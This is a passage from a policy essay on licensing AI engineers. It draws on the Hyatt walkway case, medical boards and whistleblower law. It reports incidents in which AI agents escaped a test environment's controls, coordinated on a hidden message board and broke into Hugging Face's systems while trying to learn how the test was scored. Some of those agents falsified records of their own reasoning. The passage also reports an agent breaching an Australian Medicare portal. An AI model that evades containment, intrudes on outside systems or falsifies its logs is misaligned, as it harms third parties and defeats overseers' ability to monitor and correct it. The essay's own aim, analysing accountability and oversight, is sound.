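The engineers missed another chance after part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid their firm an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel but reported that it had also checked the walkways and found them satisfactory. An AI company would do much the same if it promised a safety test, skipped it and announced that the model had passed.

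Missouri's engineering board began its case in February 1984. A 27-day hearing led to a 442-page decision, and in January 1986 the board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate to practise. An appeal court upheld the revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors*, in an opinion by Judge Smith (1988).

AI engineers would probably try some of the defences the court rejected. Duncan and Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The court replied that custom could not override a statute that made the engineer responsible. Gillum also objected to being punished for Duncan's mistakes, but the court held that by using his seal he had accepted a duty he could not delegate. The engineers also pointed out that one of their alleged errors, over the strength of the rods, had not caused the collapse.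 The court answered that the board could have disciplined them for the design even if the walkways had never fallen.

Gillum also lost his licences in other states. Alabama revoked one in June 1986, and he surrendered others in Colorado in 1987 and Wisconsin in 1988, according to the Wisconsin Department of Regulation & Licensing. ASCE, a voluntary association, was more lenient. Its conduct committee recommended expelling him, but its board instead suspended his membership for three years because it did not think he had been grossly negligent.

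A seal could work for AI even if most of a developer's staff needed no licence. Missouri exempted the fabricator's employees from licensing, but the court concluded that legislators could not have meant the exemption to relieve licensed engineers of responsibility for those employees' work. The state also let an engineering firm's unlicensed staff do engineering if a licensed engineer directed, supervised and checked it. A law could treat AI systems as unlicensed assistants too, though the engineer would have to supervise them closely enough to vouch for the work by signing it.

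Deciding what an AI engineer's signature should cover would be harder. By 2005 Missouri had reworded its law so that the seal applied to the engineer's documents instead of the whole project (the Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used, effect of* (2005)). If the signature covered a whole frontier model, it would leave no gaps in responsibility, but few people could honestly sign. A structural engineer can calculate whether a connection will hold the load set by the building code, but no comparable calculation shows whether a model will ever attack another company. An AI engineer could more reasonably certify that a team had run particular tests and investigated every alarm.

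### The Hugging Face break-in as a disciplinary case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was supposed to keep the AI agents off the internet and apart from each other. The agents got round the controls, shared information on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

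Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but some staff had seen warning signs. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to the agents but decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

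If a licensing board had existed, any complaint made before Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July would probably have had to come from inside OpenAI or Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July. Once OpenAI had told Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have complained about the company, but it probably would not have known which engineer to name.

The board would have had several people to consider. The events in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but the defences are guesses.

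| Who might face a charge | What happened | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The team that saw the first signs | It observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May | Its members told somebody, or could not have known what the agents would do next |
| The staff on call on 27 June | They advised that the test did not have to stop | Strange activity is normal in a hacking test, and they knew of no harm to outsiders |
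| The leaders who handled the outage in July | OpenAI resumed testing after repairs | They did not know how significant the message board was |
| The designers of the test environment | Agents escaped from it | The agents used flaws that nobody had known about |
| The researchers who trained the main model | They trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents | Both abilities are useful, and nobody told it to attack a company |

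A board would also have difficulty finding a rule that any individual at OpenAI had broken. No one there needed a licence in July 2026, and California's SB 53 puts its duties on the company. OpenAI did not sign the Joint Commitment, which includes a promise to keep models from hacking into other systems, until September. A board could not fairly punish an engineer for breaking that promise in July, two months before the company made it.

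A law like Missouri's might have filled the gap. Missouri's allowed discipline for gross negligence, which the Hyatt tribunal defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". The court accepted that a statute need not list every forbidden act. But a licensing board would still have to establish what the duty was. In the Hyatt case, the board could cite the building code and the firm's own procedures, which required a detailed check of special connections like those that failed. Rechtien concludes that a firm may be worse off with a policy it ignores than with no policy. A board could use an AI company's safety framework as evidence in the same way, but companies might then promise less in their frameworks.

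OpenAI would hold most of the evidence. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, which gave them more than a thousand records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. However, the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own handling of the investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

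Some agents had worked out how to falsify those records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. In any case, a board would need different evidence to discipline an engineer, such as messages showing who knew about the May warning and whom they told. It would also need the power to demand those messages and question staff under oath.

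The case would probably stall when the board tried to charge someone. The people who saw the first signs may have had no power to stop the July tests, and the leaders who might have stopped them did not understand what the team had seen. Ignorance is a good defence to a charge of conscious indifference, unless the law required the accused to find out. Paul Munger, who chaired the Missouri board, saw a similar failure in the Hyatt case, where responsibility was "delegated" but "not really picked up" (ENR's *Paul Munger, Hyatt Walkway Collapse Investigator and Design License Arbiter*).

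Perhaps nobody should lose a career over the break-in. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but it reached that view with hindsight. If a board punished the staff on call for a judgement that seemed reasonable on 27 June, other engineers might avoid on-call work or stop writing down their doubts. A board could more easily justify disciplining someone who had signed a statement that they had looked into all the earlier alarms when they had not.

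### The odds for an individual engineer

The deterrence formula used above for doctors shows how much a signature could matter. Measuring gains and losses in years of the engineer's current pay gives the same result whatever the salary. The example below rests on these assumptions:

- Losing the licence would halve the engineer's pay for ten years, a loss of five years' pay.
- Skipping a promised test would bring the engineer a bonus and a rise in share value worth one year's pay.
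- The engineer cares only about money.

The threat of revocation would deter this engineer only if the chance of losing the licence were above 20%. That chance depends on how likely the board is to learn of the breach, prove who was responsible and then revoke the licence. The percentages in the first three columns are illustrative, because no AI licensing board exists and so there are no real figures.

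| Arrangement | Board learns of the breach | Board proves who was responsible | Board revokes the licence | Overall chance | Expected loss, in years of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large team, nobody signs | 40% | 20% | 50% | 4% | 0.2 |
| One engineer signs | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% | 0.9 |
| One engineer signs and an outside auditor sees the records | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% | 1.8 |

In this example, the signature makes the expected loss four and a half times larger, but still slightly less than the gain from skipping the test. Adding an auditor raises the expected loss above the gain. But if other software jobs paid only 10% less, losing the licence would cost one year's pay over the decade. The expected loss would then be 0.36 years' pay even with an auditor, and skipping the test would be worth the risk.

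The figure for detection may be the hardest of these to raise. METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such a log would help a board find breaches that never hurt an outsider.

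### Rare disasters with no patient to complain

The break-in at Hugging Face had an obvious victim with the skill to detect an attack. If a model gave many criminals slightly better advice, their victims would have no reason to suspect the model, let alone the engineer who had skipped a test. A licensing board that relied on complaints, as medical boards largely do, might never learn about the skipped test.

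Penalties would also deter very little if the board waited for harm before acting. Suppose skipping a test creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that costs the public a billion dollars. Each skipped test then costs the public $1 million on average. But if the board acts only after a disaster, the engineer in the example has at most a 0.1% chance of losing five years' pay, an average loss of less than two days' pay. The threat would not grow much for a larger disaster, because the board can do no more than end the engineer's career.

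The board would therefore have to punish the skipped test itself, as the Hyatt court allowed. It could also demand more care where a mistake could do more damage. The Hyatt court reasoned that an error that might be mere inadvertence in a harmless part of a building could be gross negligence in a part that many lives depended on.

Because disasters would be rare, an AI board would also have little experience. Medical boards see the same kinds of misconduct every year, and doctors can learn from published cases what will lose them their licence. An AI board might go for years without a major case, then have to decide one under intense public pressure. Regular checks of signed test records would give it smaller cases to learn from and remind engineers that the board was monitoring them.

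### What a signatory would check

A named signatory could make AI safer even if the board never punished anybody, because people who have to sign a statement have a reason to ask for proof that it is true. Before OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, a signatory would have wanted to know about every recent alarm and every sign that an agent had escaped its restrictions. Asking might have brought the May observation and the June alarm to someone who could have kept testing paused.

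The experiments on oaths give this argument some support, since specific promises did best in them. A signature would also protect careful engineers, who could point to the form when a manager asked why they needed another day.

The Hyatt case is a warning against expecting too much from a required signature. Gillum had a seal and a career to lose, but still signed without making sure anyone had done the checks. He supervised more than 60 projects and could not have examined them all himself. An AI company could similarly give hundreds of approvals to one overworked engineer, or choose somebody who rarely asked questions. To prevent this, the law could limit how many projects one person signs for and require that person to attach the test results and alarm log to each statement.

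The law would also have to require a signature before a company tests a powerful model with reduced safeguards, and again before the company restarts a test it stopped for safety reasons. A rule requiring a signature only before release would not have applied to the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

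## Whether a licence would let an engineer refuse an order

If the law requires an engineer's signature before a test, the engineer can stop the test by refusing to sign. The manager may then threaten to fire the engineer and ask a colleague to sign instead. Sharma argues that licensed engineers could refuse orders that conflict with professional standards, even if the company was as keen as ever to move fast. For that to work, four things must happen:

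1. The engineer tells the manager that obeying would cost the licence. The board must have a rule against the act, and the rule must be clear enough that both of them can see the order breaks it.
2. The engineer holds firm. Losing the licence must be a more serious threat than losing the job.
3. The manager cannot find a replacement. Everyone able to do the work must need the same licence and must also fear losing it.
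4. The company gives way. It must be unable to get the rule changed, and unwilling to break the law by using somebody without a licence.

In the earlier example of an engineer who signs test statements and whose records are seen by an outside auditor, the expected loss from breaking a promise was 1.8 years' pay. If refusing an order would cost that engineer more than this, the licence would not be enough. Someone who earns $1 million a year and would forfeit $2 million in shares if fired stands to lose two years' pay in shares alone.

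A company may also find a replacement more easily than the argument assumes. Suppose it employs 20 engineers with the right licence, and each has a 2% chance of agreeing to break the rule. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 200 engineers, it is about 98%. One engineer's refusal might make colleagues more reluctant, but a large company needs only one of them to agree.

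### Doctors and executions in North Carolina

Sharma cites doctors' refusal to carry out executions as an example of a profession deciding a moral question for itself. North Carolina tested whether such a decision could bind a state that wanted the doctors' help.

The AMA's ethics policy forbids doctors to take part in executions. In January 2007 North Carolina's medical board adopted a policy based on it, the only one of its kind in the country, according to *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009). A 1909 state law required a doctor to be present, so the board allowed doctors to attend. But it threatened to discipline any doctor who did more, such as monitoring the prisoner's vital signs or starting an intravenous line.

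Clearinghouse's *North Carolina Department of Correction v. North Carolina Medical Board* describes what happened next. In February the governor and the Council of State approved an execution procedure that required a doctor to monitor the prisoner's body and tell the warden about any signs of undue suffering. A doctor who followed the procedure would break the board's rule. On 6 March the corrections department told a court that it could not carry out Allen Holman's execution, scheduled for three days later, because no doctor would risk discipline. The court cancelled the execution.

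The threat to doctors' licences had therefore stopped the state from doing something it wanted to do. The department sued the board on the same day, so it had a reason to stress the shortage of doctors, but it did not find a doctor in time.

A judge rejected the rule in September 2007, holding that the board could not forbid doctors to perform tasks set by statute, and in May 2009 the state's supreme court agreed by four votes to three. The majority thought it illogical to read the 1909 law as requiring a doctor to be present but do nothing. A dissenting opinion quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court overrules state medical boards ban on doctor participation* argued that the policy was within the board's authority and that only the legislature should change that authority. The law that defines the practice of medicine, as published by the North Carolina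 General Assembly, now excludes assisting with an execution.

The AMA said the ruling did not affect its own policy. A doctor could still cite that policy when refusing to help, but could no longer say that they would lose their licence for helping. North Carolina has not executed anyone since 2006, for other reasons, so we do not know whether the state would now find a willing doctor.

Some doctors in Georgia asked their medical board to punish colleagues who helped with executions, but the state's supreme court ruled in January 2008 that the doctors who complained had no standing to do so. Deborah Denno, a law professor at Fordham University, said most medical boards had been "very passive" on the subject and tended to act only when medicine was getting bad publicity.

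Sharma hopes a licence would let engineers refuse work that the government itself supports, such as police use of facial recognition. But a licence would protect engineers least when they refuse the government, because the government decides what the licence forbids. If an AI board banned engineers from working on fully autonomous weapons, Congress could overrule it as soon as the Pentagon objected. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's demands because a company may turn down a contract.

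### When the pressure comes from an employer

Orders to break a safety pledge would more often come from an employer, which cannot rewrite a state's rules by itself. Sharma gives the example of a hospital that wants a doctor to see twice as many patients a day. She says the hospital cannot demand this if it would force the doctor to give substandard care. She also expects employers who pay for malpractice insurance to avoid pushing their staff into such care.

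The example shows how a licence ought to work, but it does not show that doctors usually win such disputes. A hospital would rarely order a doctor to commit malpractice, and would be more likely to book so many patients that the doctor had to hurry. The doctor would then have to decide when hurried care became negligent, and the hospital could argue that other doctors managed the same number of patients.

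AI engineers can face the same kind of pressure. Before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives dismissed the warnings and told the employees to hurry so that the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report. The employees said the company added no security measures, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

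A licence would have helped those two employees only if the licensing board had a specific rule. A rule to "monitor models appropriately" would have left them arguing with their managers about what was appropriate. If the rule had banned any hacking test without a named monitoring system running, they could have pointed out that the system was off. Even then, they could have stopped the test only if it needed their approval.

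### What AI employees have done without a licence

Some AI employees have taken considerable personal risks to speak out. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. The law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

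In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Whistleblowers also told the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

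It can be hard to tell whether a company has punished someone for speaking up. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it did not fire her over her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and that other employees will draw their own lessons.

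Speaking out in a large group is safer than doing so alone. On 28 July 2026, staff of several leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the total later reached 1,171. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" it.

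The letter shows that many engineers will voice concern in public without a licence to protect them. But they were asking the government to act, which is less risky than defying an employer, and some of them help to run the companies. None of them promised to stop work, and the reason they gave was that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. A licence that applied in only one country would leave some of that pressure in place.

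### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers from frontier AI. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can safely report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. That includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, so the protection already covers reports of some broken pledges.

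Protections are much narrower when a danger breaks no law. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger. Someone who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because the expected harm might have been below the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

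Large developers must also give these safety staff a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly and its board quarterly. This might have got the two OpenAI employees' warning to the board even though executives rejected it, but a quarterly report could have arrived too late.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop. The state's fine is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer. Contractors get no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

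No federal law is designed for AI whistleblowers. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican and Democratic senators introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Someone fired for such a report could get the job back, with double the lost pay. Companies could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights. In June 2026, two senators proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve them that August.

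Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the words "failure to appropriately respond" could let a company point to almost any response, however superficial, and claim that the employee had no protection. OpenAI's executives, for example, did respond to the two employees, but only to tell them to hurry.

### Reporting and refusing

The OpenAI warnings also show the limits of whistleblower protection. The published accounts report that executives ignored the two employees, but not that anyone punished them. A law against retaliation would have made it safer for them to speak, but it would not have made anyone listen. LawAI adds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk if a company has broken no law.

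The federal bill protects people who report problems or help investigators, but not people who refuse orders. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to also protect employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law. Federal employees already have a similar right.

California employers already may not punish an employee for refusing to take part in something that would violate a state or federal law, according to a notice from CSUSB, a state university. SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework binding, so an engineer in California should be able to refuse an order to skip a test the framework requires. This protection does not cover promises outside the framework, and the company could change the framework before giving the order, although it would have to publish its reasons for any material change.

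California gives engineers a right to refuse, whereas a licence could impose a duty to refuse. If one engineer in California refuses to skip the test, a colleague can agree to skip it at no personal risk. Under a licensing rule, the colleague would risk the same penalty for agreeing as the first engineer would have.

| What the person does | California law now | Federal bill | A licence on its own |
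|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a breach of the law | Protects any employee | Protects them if the breach is of federal law | Gives no protection |
| Reports a serious danger that breaks no law | Protects some safety staff, if the risk is catastrophic | Protects them if the company failed to respond appropriately | Gives no protection |
| Refuses an order to break the law | Protects any employee | Gives no express protection | Requires refusal, if the board's rules forbid the act |
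| Does any of these as a contractor | Gives no protection | Gives the same protection as for employees | Applies the same rules, if the work needs a licence |

An engineer who refused an order would keep the licence, but the company could still fire them, and they might lose valuable shares too. A law that created a duty to refuse should therefore also protect engineers who carried it out. California already protects employees who refuse to break a state regulation, so the licensing board could extend that protection to these engineers by issuing its rules as regulations.

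### Whether engineers need protection

AI engineers can refuse an order more easily than most employees. They are well paid and rivals want to hire them, so many could leave without much hardship. Sharma thinks a portable licence would make it easier for engineers to leave a large company and start their own, because investors would trust the licence. But leading AI engineers already do this without a licence, and a new licensing requirement could make it harder for their new companies to hire staff.

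Leaving is harder for some engineers than for others. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled whether a wrongly dismissed employee can recover shares they had not yet fully earned, and they want the federal bill to cover such shares explicitly. The bill also leaves out immigration status. An engineer on a work visa might have to leave the country after being fired, which is a much greater threat than a few months without pay.

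Even an engineer who can afford to resign may achieve little by doing so. The company loses a critic and can carry on with the test, and the engineer can no longer see what is happening inside the company. Resignations would slow a company down only if many people left together or the company could not replace those who left.

AI is making people easier to replace. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development tasks. A project that once needed the cooperation of fifty engineers might soon need only one manager to give the instructions. If AI systems can do the work, a licensing rule that binds every human replacement will not force the company to withdraw the order.

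A refusal would still matter if the law required a licensed person to approve the test, however much of the work AI had done. The company would then look for another engineer willing to sign, and a large company would probably find one. The law could make this harder by requiring the company to report every refusal to the board and to show the refusing engineer's written reasons to anyone it asked to sign instead.

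## Licences and borders

A licensing board has power only where its government's law applies, so a licence restrains people less if their work can easily move. A company that cannot find anyone willing to sign off on its work in one state could look in another, or send the work abroad. Doctors' work is harder to move than AI engineers' work, but some doctors have still escaped a bad record by moving.

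### Why territory suits medicine

The US Constitution leaves the protection of public health largely to the states, so each state licenses its own doctors. FSMB's *Understanding Medical Regulation in the United States* counts 70 medical boards, including those in the territories and the separate boards that some states have for osteopathic doctors. The board where the patient is located governs the treatment. According to the Oregon Medical Board's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact and Oregon*, a doctor needs a licence in the patient's state even if they hold one elsewhere. If a doctor in Oregon treats a patient in Minnesota by video, Minnesota's board can discipline the doctor.

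This rule gives power to the state that has the most reason to use it, since the injured person and much of the evidence are usually there. Doctors know where the patient is before treatment starts, so they know whose rules apply. A doctor who wants to keep the same patients can't avoid those rules by moving the office to another state.

### Doctors who started again elsewhere

The rule does much less for patients in other states. A doctor who loses or gives up a licence can apply for one in another state, or use one they already hold there. Advisory Board (2019), a health care research company, describes an investigation that used records from state boards, courts and other sources to follow cases dating back to 2013. The investigation found more than 250 doctors who had surrendered a licence in one state but could still practise in another. About a third of them faced no restrictions or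 public disclosure in the second state. One doctor had surrendered licences in California, Louisiana and New York over several years.

Curtis Law Firm's *Doctors practice in other states after serious errors* (2019) describes a surgeon who operated on seven patients in Wisconsin, two of whom died. He surrendered his licence there and immediately began practising in New York.

The total of 250 is small compared with the 1,489 serious actions that boards took in 2017 alone, but it leaves out doctors who moved after a suspension or revocation. Surrendering a licence may make it easier for a doctor to start again, because it can end a case before anyone has ruled on what they did.

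### How well the repairs work

The National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) should make such moves difficult. A licensing board can search it when a doctor applies for a licence, or enrol its doctors to receive alerts about them, according to the NPDB. In 2024 the NPDB answered more than 14.9 million queries and received over 66,000 new reports.

Many boards hardly use the data bank. In 2017 the boards in 13 states never checked it, many others checked fewer than 100 times, and only two states had automated their searches, according to Curtis Law Firm's summary of a USA Today investigation. New York spent about $3,000 on searches in 2021, Gothamist reports. At $2.50 each, that would pay for about 1,200 searches or yearly subscriptions. New York and other states that rarely use the data bank say that they have other sources for the same information and that the fees add up.

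The fees are a weak excuse for not enrolling doctors. Enrolling all of California's 155,303 doctors would cost about $390,000 a year, less than 1% of what the state's medical board spends on enforcement. Robert Oshel, a former associate director of the data bank, told Gothamist that saving this money was "shortsighted".

The data bank also has gaps, because boards do not always report their own actions to it (*Inconsistent transparency on physician sexual misconduct allegations*). A board that receives a report may still do nothing. By 2011, boards had acted against only 45% of the 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or revoked their privileges (Common Dreams, *New Public Citizen Study Questions Ability of State Medical Boards*, 2011). Oshel and Steinbrook later found an only slightly higher share.

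A board can sometimes act on another state's decision without investigating the case again. The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Restricted prescribers* lists a doctor whom California barred from practising because another state had suspended or revoked the doctor's licence. That kind of rule gives a second board less opportunity to hesitate.

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact, an agreement among states, mainly helps doctors get licences in several states faster. According to CompHealth's *Interstate Medical Licensure Compact states list and guide for 2026* (2026), 44 states, Washington D.C. and Guam have joined. Each state's medical board keeps its power to discipline doctors, under the version of the compact published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. Applicants must have no criminal or disciplinary history and must not be under investigation, as the Texas Medical Association's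 *Accelerating Access* explains. A disciplined doctor therefore can't use the faster route, but can still apply to an individual state in the ordinary way.

Doctors from abroad also need a state licence before they treat anyone, so a board can check their diplomas and past conduct. But the data bank collects American reports, so for misconduct in another country the board depends mainly on what the doctor discloses and what the former regulator is willing to send.

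### Which place counts for an AI model

A company can train a model in one country and run it in a second, and the model can do harm in a third. If someone copies the weights, the model can run in many more places without the company's help. Legislators writing a licensing law would have to decide which of these places gives a licensing board power over the engineer.

| Rule | Board with power over the engineer | How a company or engineer could avoid it |
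|---|---|---|
| Where the engineer works | The board at the engineer's place of work | Have somebody approve the model from another country |
| Where training takes place | The board at the data centre | Rent computers elsewhere |
| Where the model runs | The board at the host's data centre | Move the service, or publish the weights |
| Where the customers are | A board in every country where the company sells the model | Leave that market, or use the model only inside the company |
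| Where the harm happens | A board in the victim's country | Stay out of that country |

The last rule is closest to medicine's, but it would work badly because an engineer can't know in advance which country a model will harm. A careful engineer would need a licence almost everywhere. The rule about customers is more practical, because a company chooses where to sell. But it wouldn't cover models that never go on sale, and an unreleased model caused the first known incident of this kind in Australia.

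### The breach of the Australian Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

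OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. It later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted it should have handled its response better.

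No board anywhere licensed AI engineers at the time. Suppose both Australia and California had licensed them, and the engineers responsible worked in California. Australia's board would have had the stronger interest in the case but little power over the engineers, because it could not revoke a licence it had never issued. It could have banned them from future work in Australia, but that would probably have affected them little. Even if Australian law had made their work a crime, Australia would have needed the United States to extradite them.

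California's board could have revoked their licences, but only if its statute covered harm to foreigners and the board heard about the case. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI on 10 September, so any earlier complaint would almost certainly have had to come from inside the company. A duty to report to the home regulator would not by itself have ensured that Australia was told, because California's officials might not have passed the report on. A duty to tell the victim within 15 days, counted from 12 August, would have informed Australia by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it found out.

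Australia did have some power over OpenAI as a company. The inquiry into the breach was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that they will not. When a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Avinash Singh, a lawyer interviewed in Taylor's *Humans or robots?* (2026), says no Australian offence covers harm that an AI system causes without human intent or negligence.

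The government plans to fill that gap with a law in 2027, and is considering making it an offence to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The new duties would apply to frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. OpenAI could lose customers there, but a developer with no Australian business could have caused the same breach, and the threat of losing the market would not have deterred it.

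Australia's review also recommended looking at protections for AI developers who report incidents and near misses. A licensing board could undermine these protections if it used the reports as evidence against the people who filed them. An engineer who expected to lose a licence over a report would have a reason not to search old training runs for another breach. One compromise would be to protect people who report promptly but still punish anyone who knowingly signed a false statement.

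### Three exits for a disciplined engineer

Suppose California requires a licensed engineer to certify every safety test of a frontier model. The state's licensing board then revokes an engineer's licence for certifying a test that never took place.

The engineer could join a developer in Nevada. If Nevada does not license AI engineers, nothing stops them from certifying tests there the next day. To prevent this, Nevada would need its own licensing law, a duty to check a shared register before granting a licence, and a rule that another state's revocation applies automatically there. Nevada might prefer not to pass such a law, so as to attract AI companies.

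The engineer could also move to Nevada but keep working remotely for the Californian company. If the licence requirement covered only people working in California, it would no longer apply to them. California could close this loophole by forbidding the company to test or release a model in the state without the signature of someone with a Californian licence, wherever that person lived. The engineer might still run the project and tell a more junior colleague what to sign, so the law would also have to bar people with revoked licences from supervising the people who sign.

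An engineer who loses their licence is hardest to stop if they move abroad. The new country would have to license engineers too, learn about the revocation and agree to honour it. Even if it did none of this, the United States could require an American licence holder's signature on any frontier model sold in the United States. The engineer could not sign, but could still help to build the model, and the company could sell it everywhere else.

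In the earlier deterrence example, with one named signatory and an outside auditor, skipping a test brought a gain of one year's pay and an expected loss of 1.8 years' pay. If half of the engineers who lost their licences found equally well-paid work elsewhere, the expected loss would fall to 0.9 years' pay, and skipping the test would be worth the risk. The threat of losing a licence stops being a deterrent once more than about 44% of those who lose one can find such work.

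### State, federal and international licensing

The table compares how three arrangements would deal with each exit.

| Exit | State licence | Federal licence | International register of disciplined engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job in another US state | Open, unless the other state also licenses engineers and honours the revocation | Closed | Helps only if the other state licenses engineers and checks the register |
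| Remote work for the same company | Closed for signatures, if the company needs a local licence holder to sign | Closed within the US; from abroad, closed for signatures under the same rule | Warns regulators, but does not stop the work |
| A job with a foreign developer | Open | Open, except for signing off models sold in the US | Closed if the new country licenses engineers and honours the entry |

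A state could probably introduce licensing first, since *Dent v. West Virginia* lets states license occupations and California already regulates frontier developers. But if 50 states created boards, they might well enforce their rules as unevenly as medical boards do. Engineers could also move to a lenient state more easily than most doctors, because they have no patients to leave behind.

A federal licence, which Sharma favours, would remove the choice between states. It would also make one board responsible for all licensing, so if that board lacked money or became too friendly with the companies, no stricter state could make up for it. But few engineers would need to sign for frontier models, so the need for expert investigators is another reason to prefer one national board to dozens of small ones. Small countries would also be short of investigators. After Australia announced its plans,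 the Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find capable people to test models and investigate incidents.

An international register would be less ambitious than an international licence. Each country would list the engineers it had disciplined, and the others would decide how to respond. Medicine's experience suggests that a register achieves little if boards do not check it, so participating boards should receive every new entry automatically. That would be cheap for a profession with perhaps a few thousand signatories.

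Countries would need to be able to ignore an entry, because a government might revoke the licence of an engineer who had exposed its own misuse of AI. But that freedom would also let a country protect engineers who were useful to it. Publishing the charge and the evidence with each entry would make it easier to tell whether a country was protecting a whistleblower or just someone useful.

Governments may find it easier to start by standardising incident reports than by licensing people. The *Terms of Reference* issued by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet mentions work on common global standards for reporting AI safety incidents. If a report had to name the person who approved the relevant test, regulators would have some of the information they need for a licensing register.

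### Would strict rules favour foreign rivals?

AI companies and many politicians fear that strict rules on AI would help foreign countries overtake their own, a risk states do not face when they discipline surgeons strictly. Sharma told Gosier that the United States will not slow down unless its competitors also agree to, because Chinese developers are producing comparably powerful models and have little reason to stop without a multilateral agreement. She still thinks slowing down is important.

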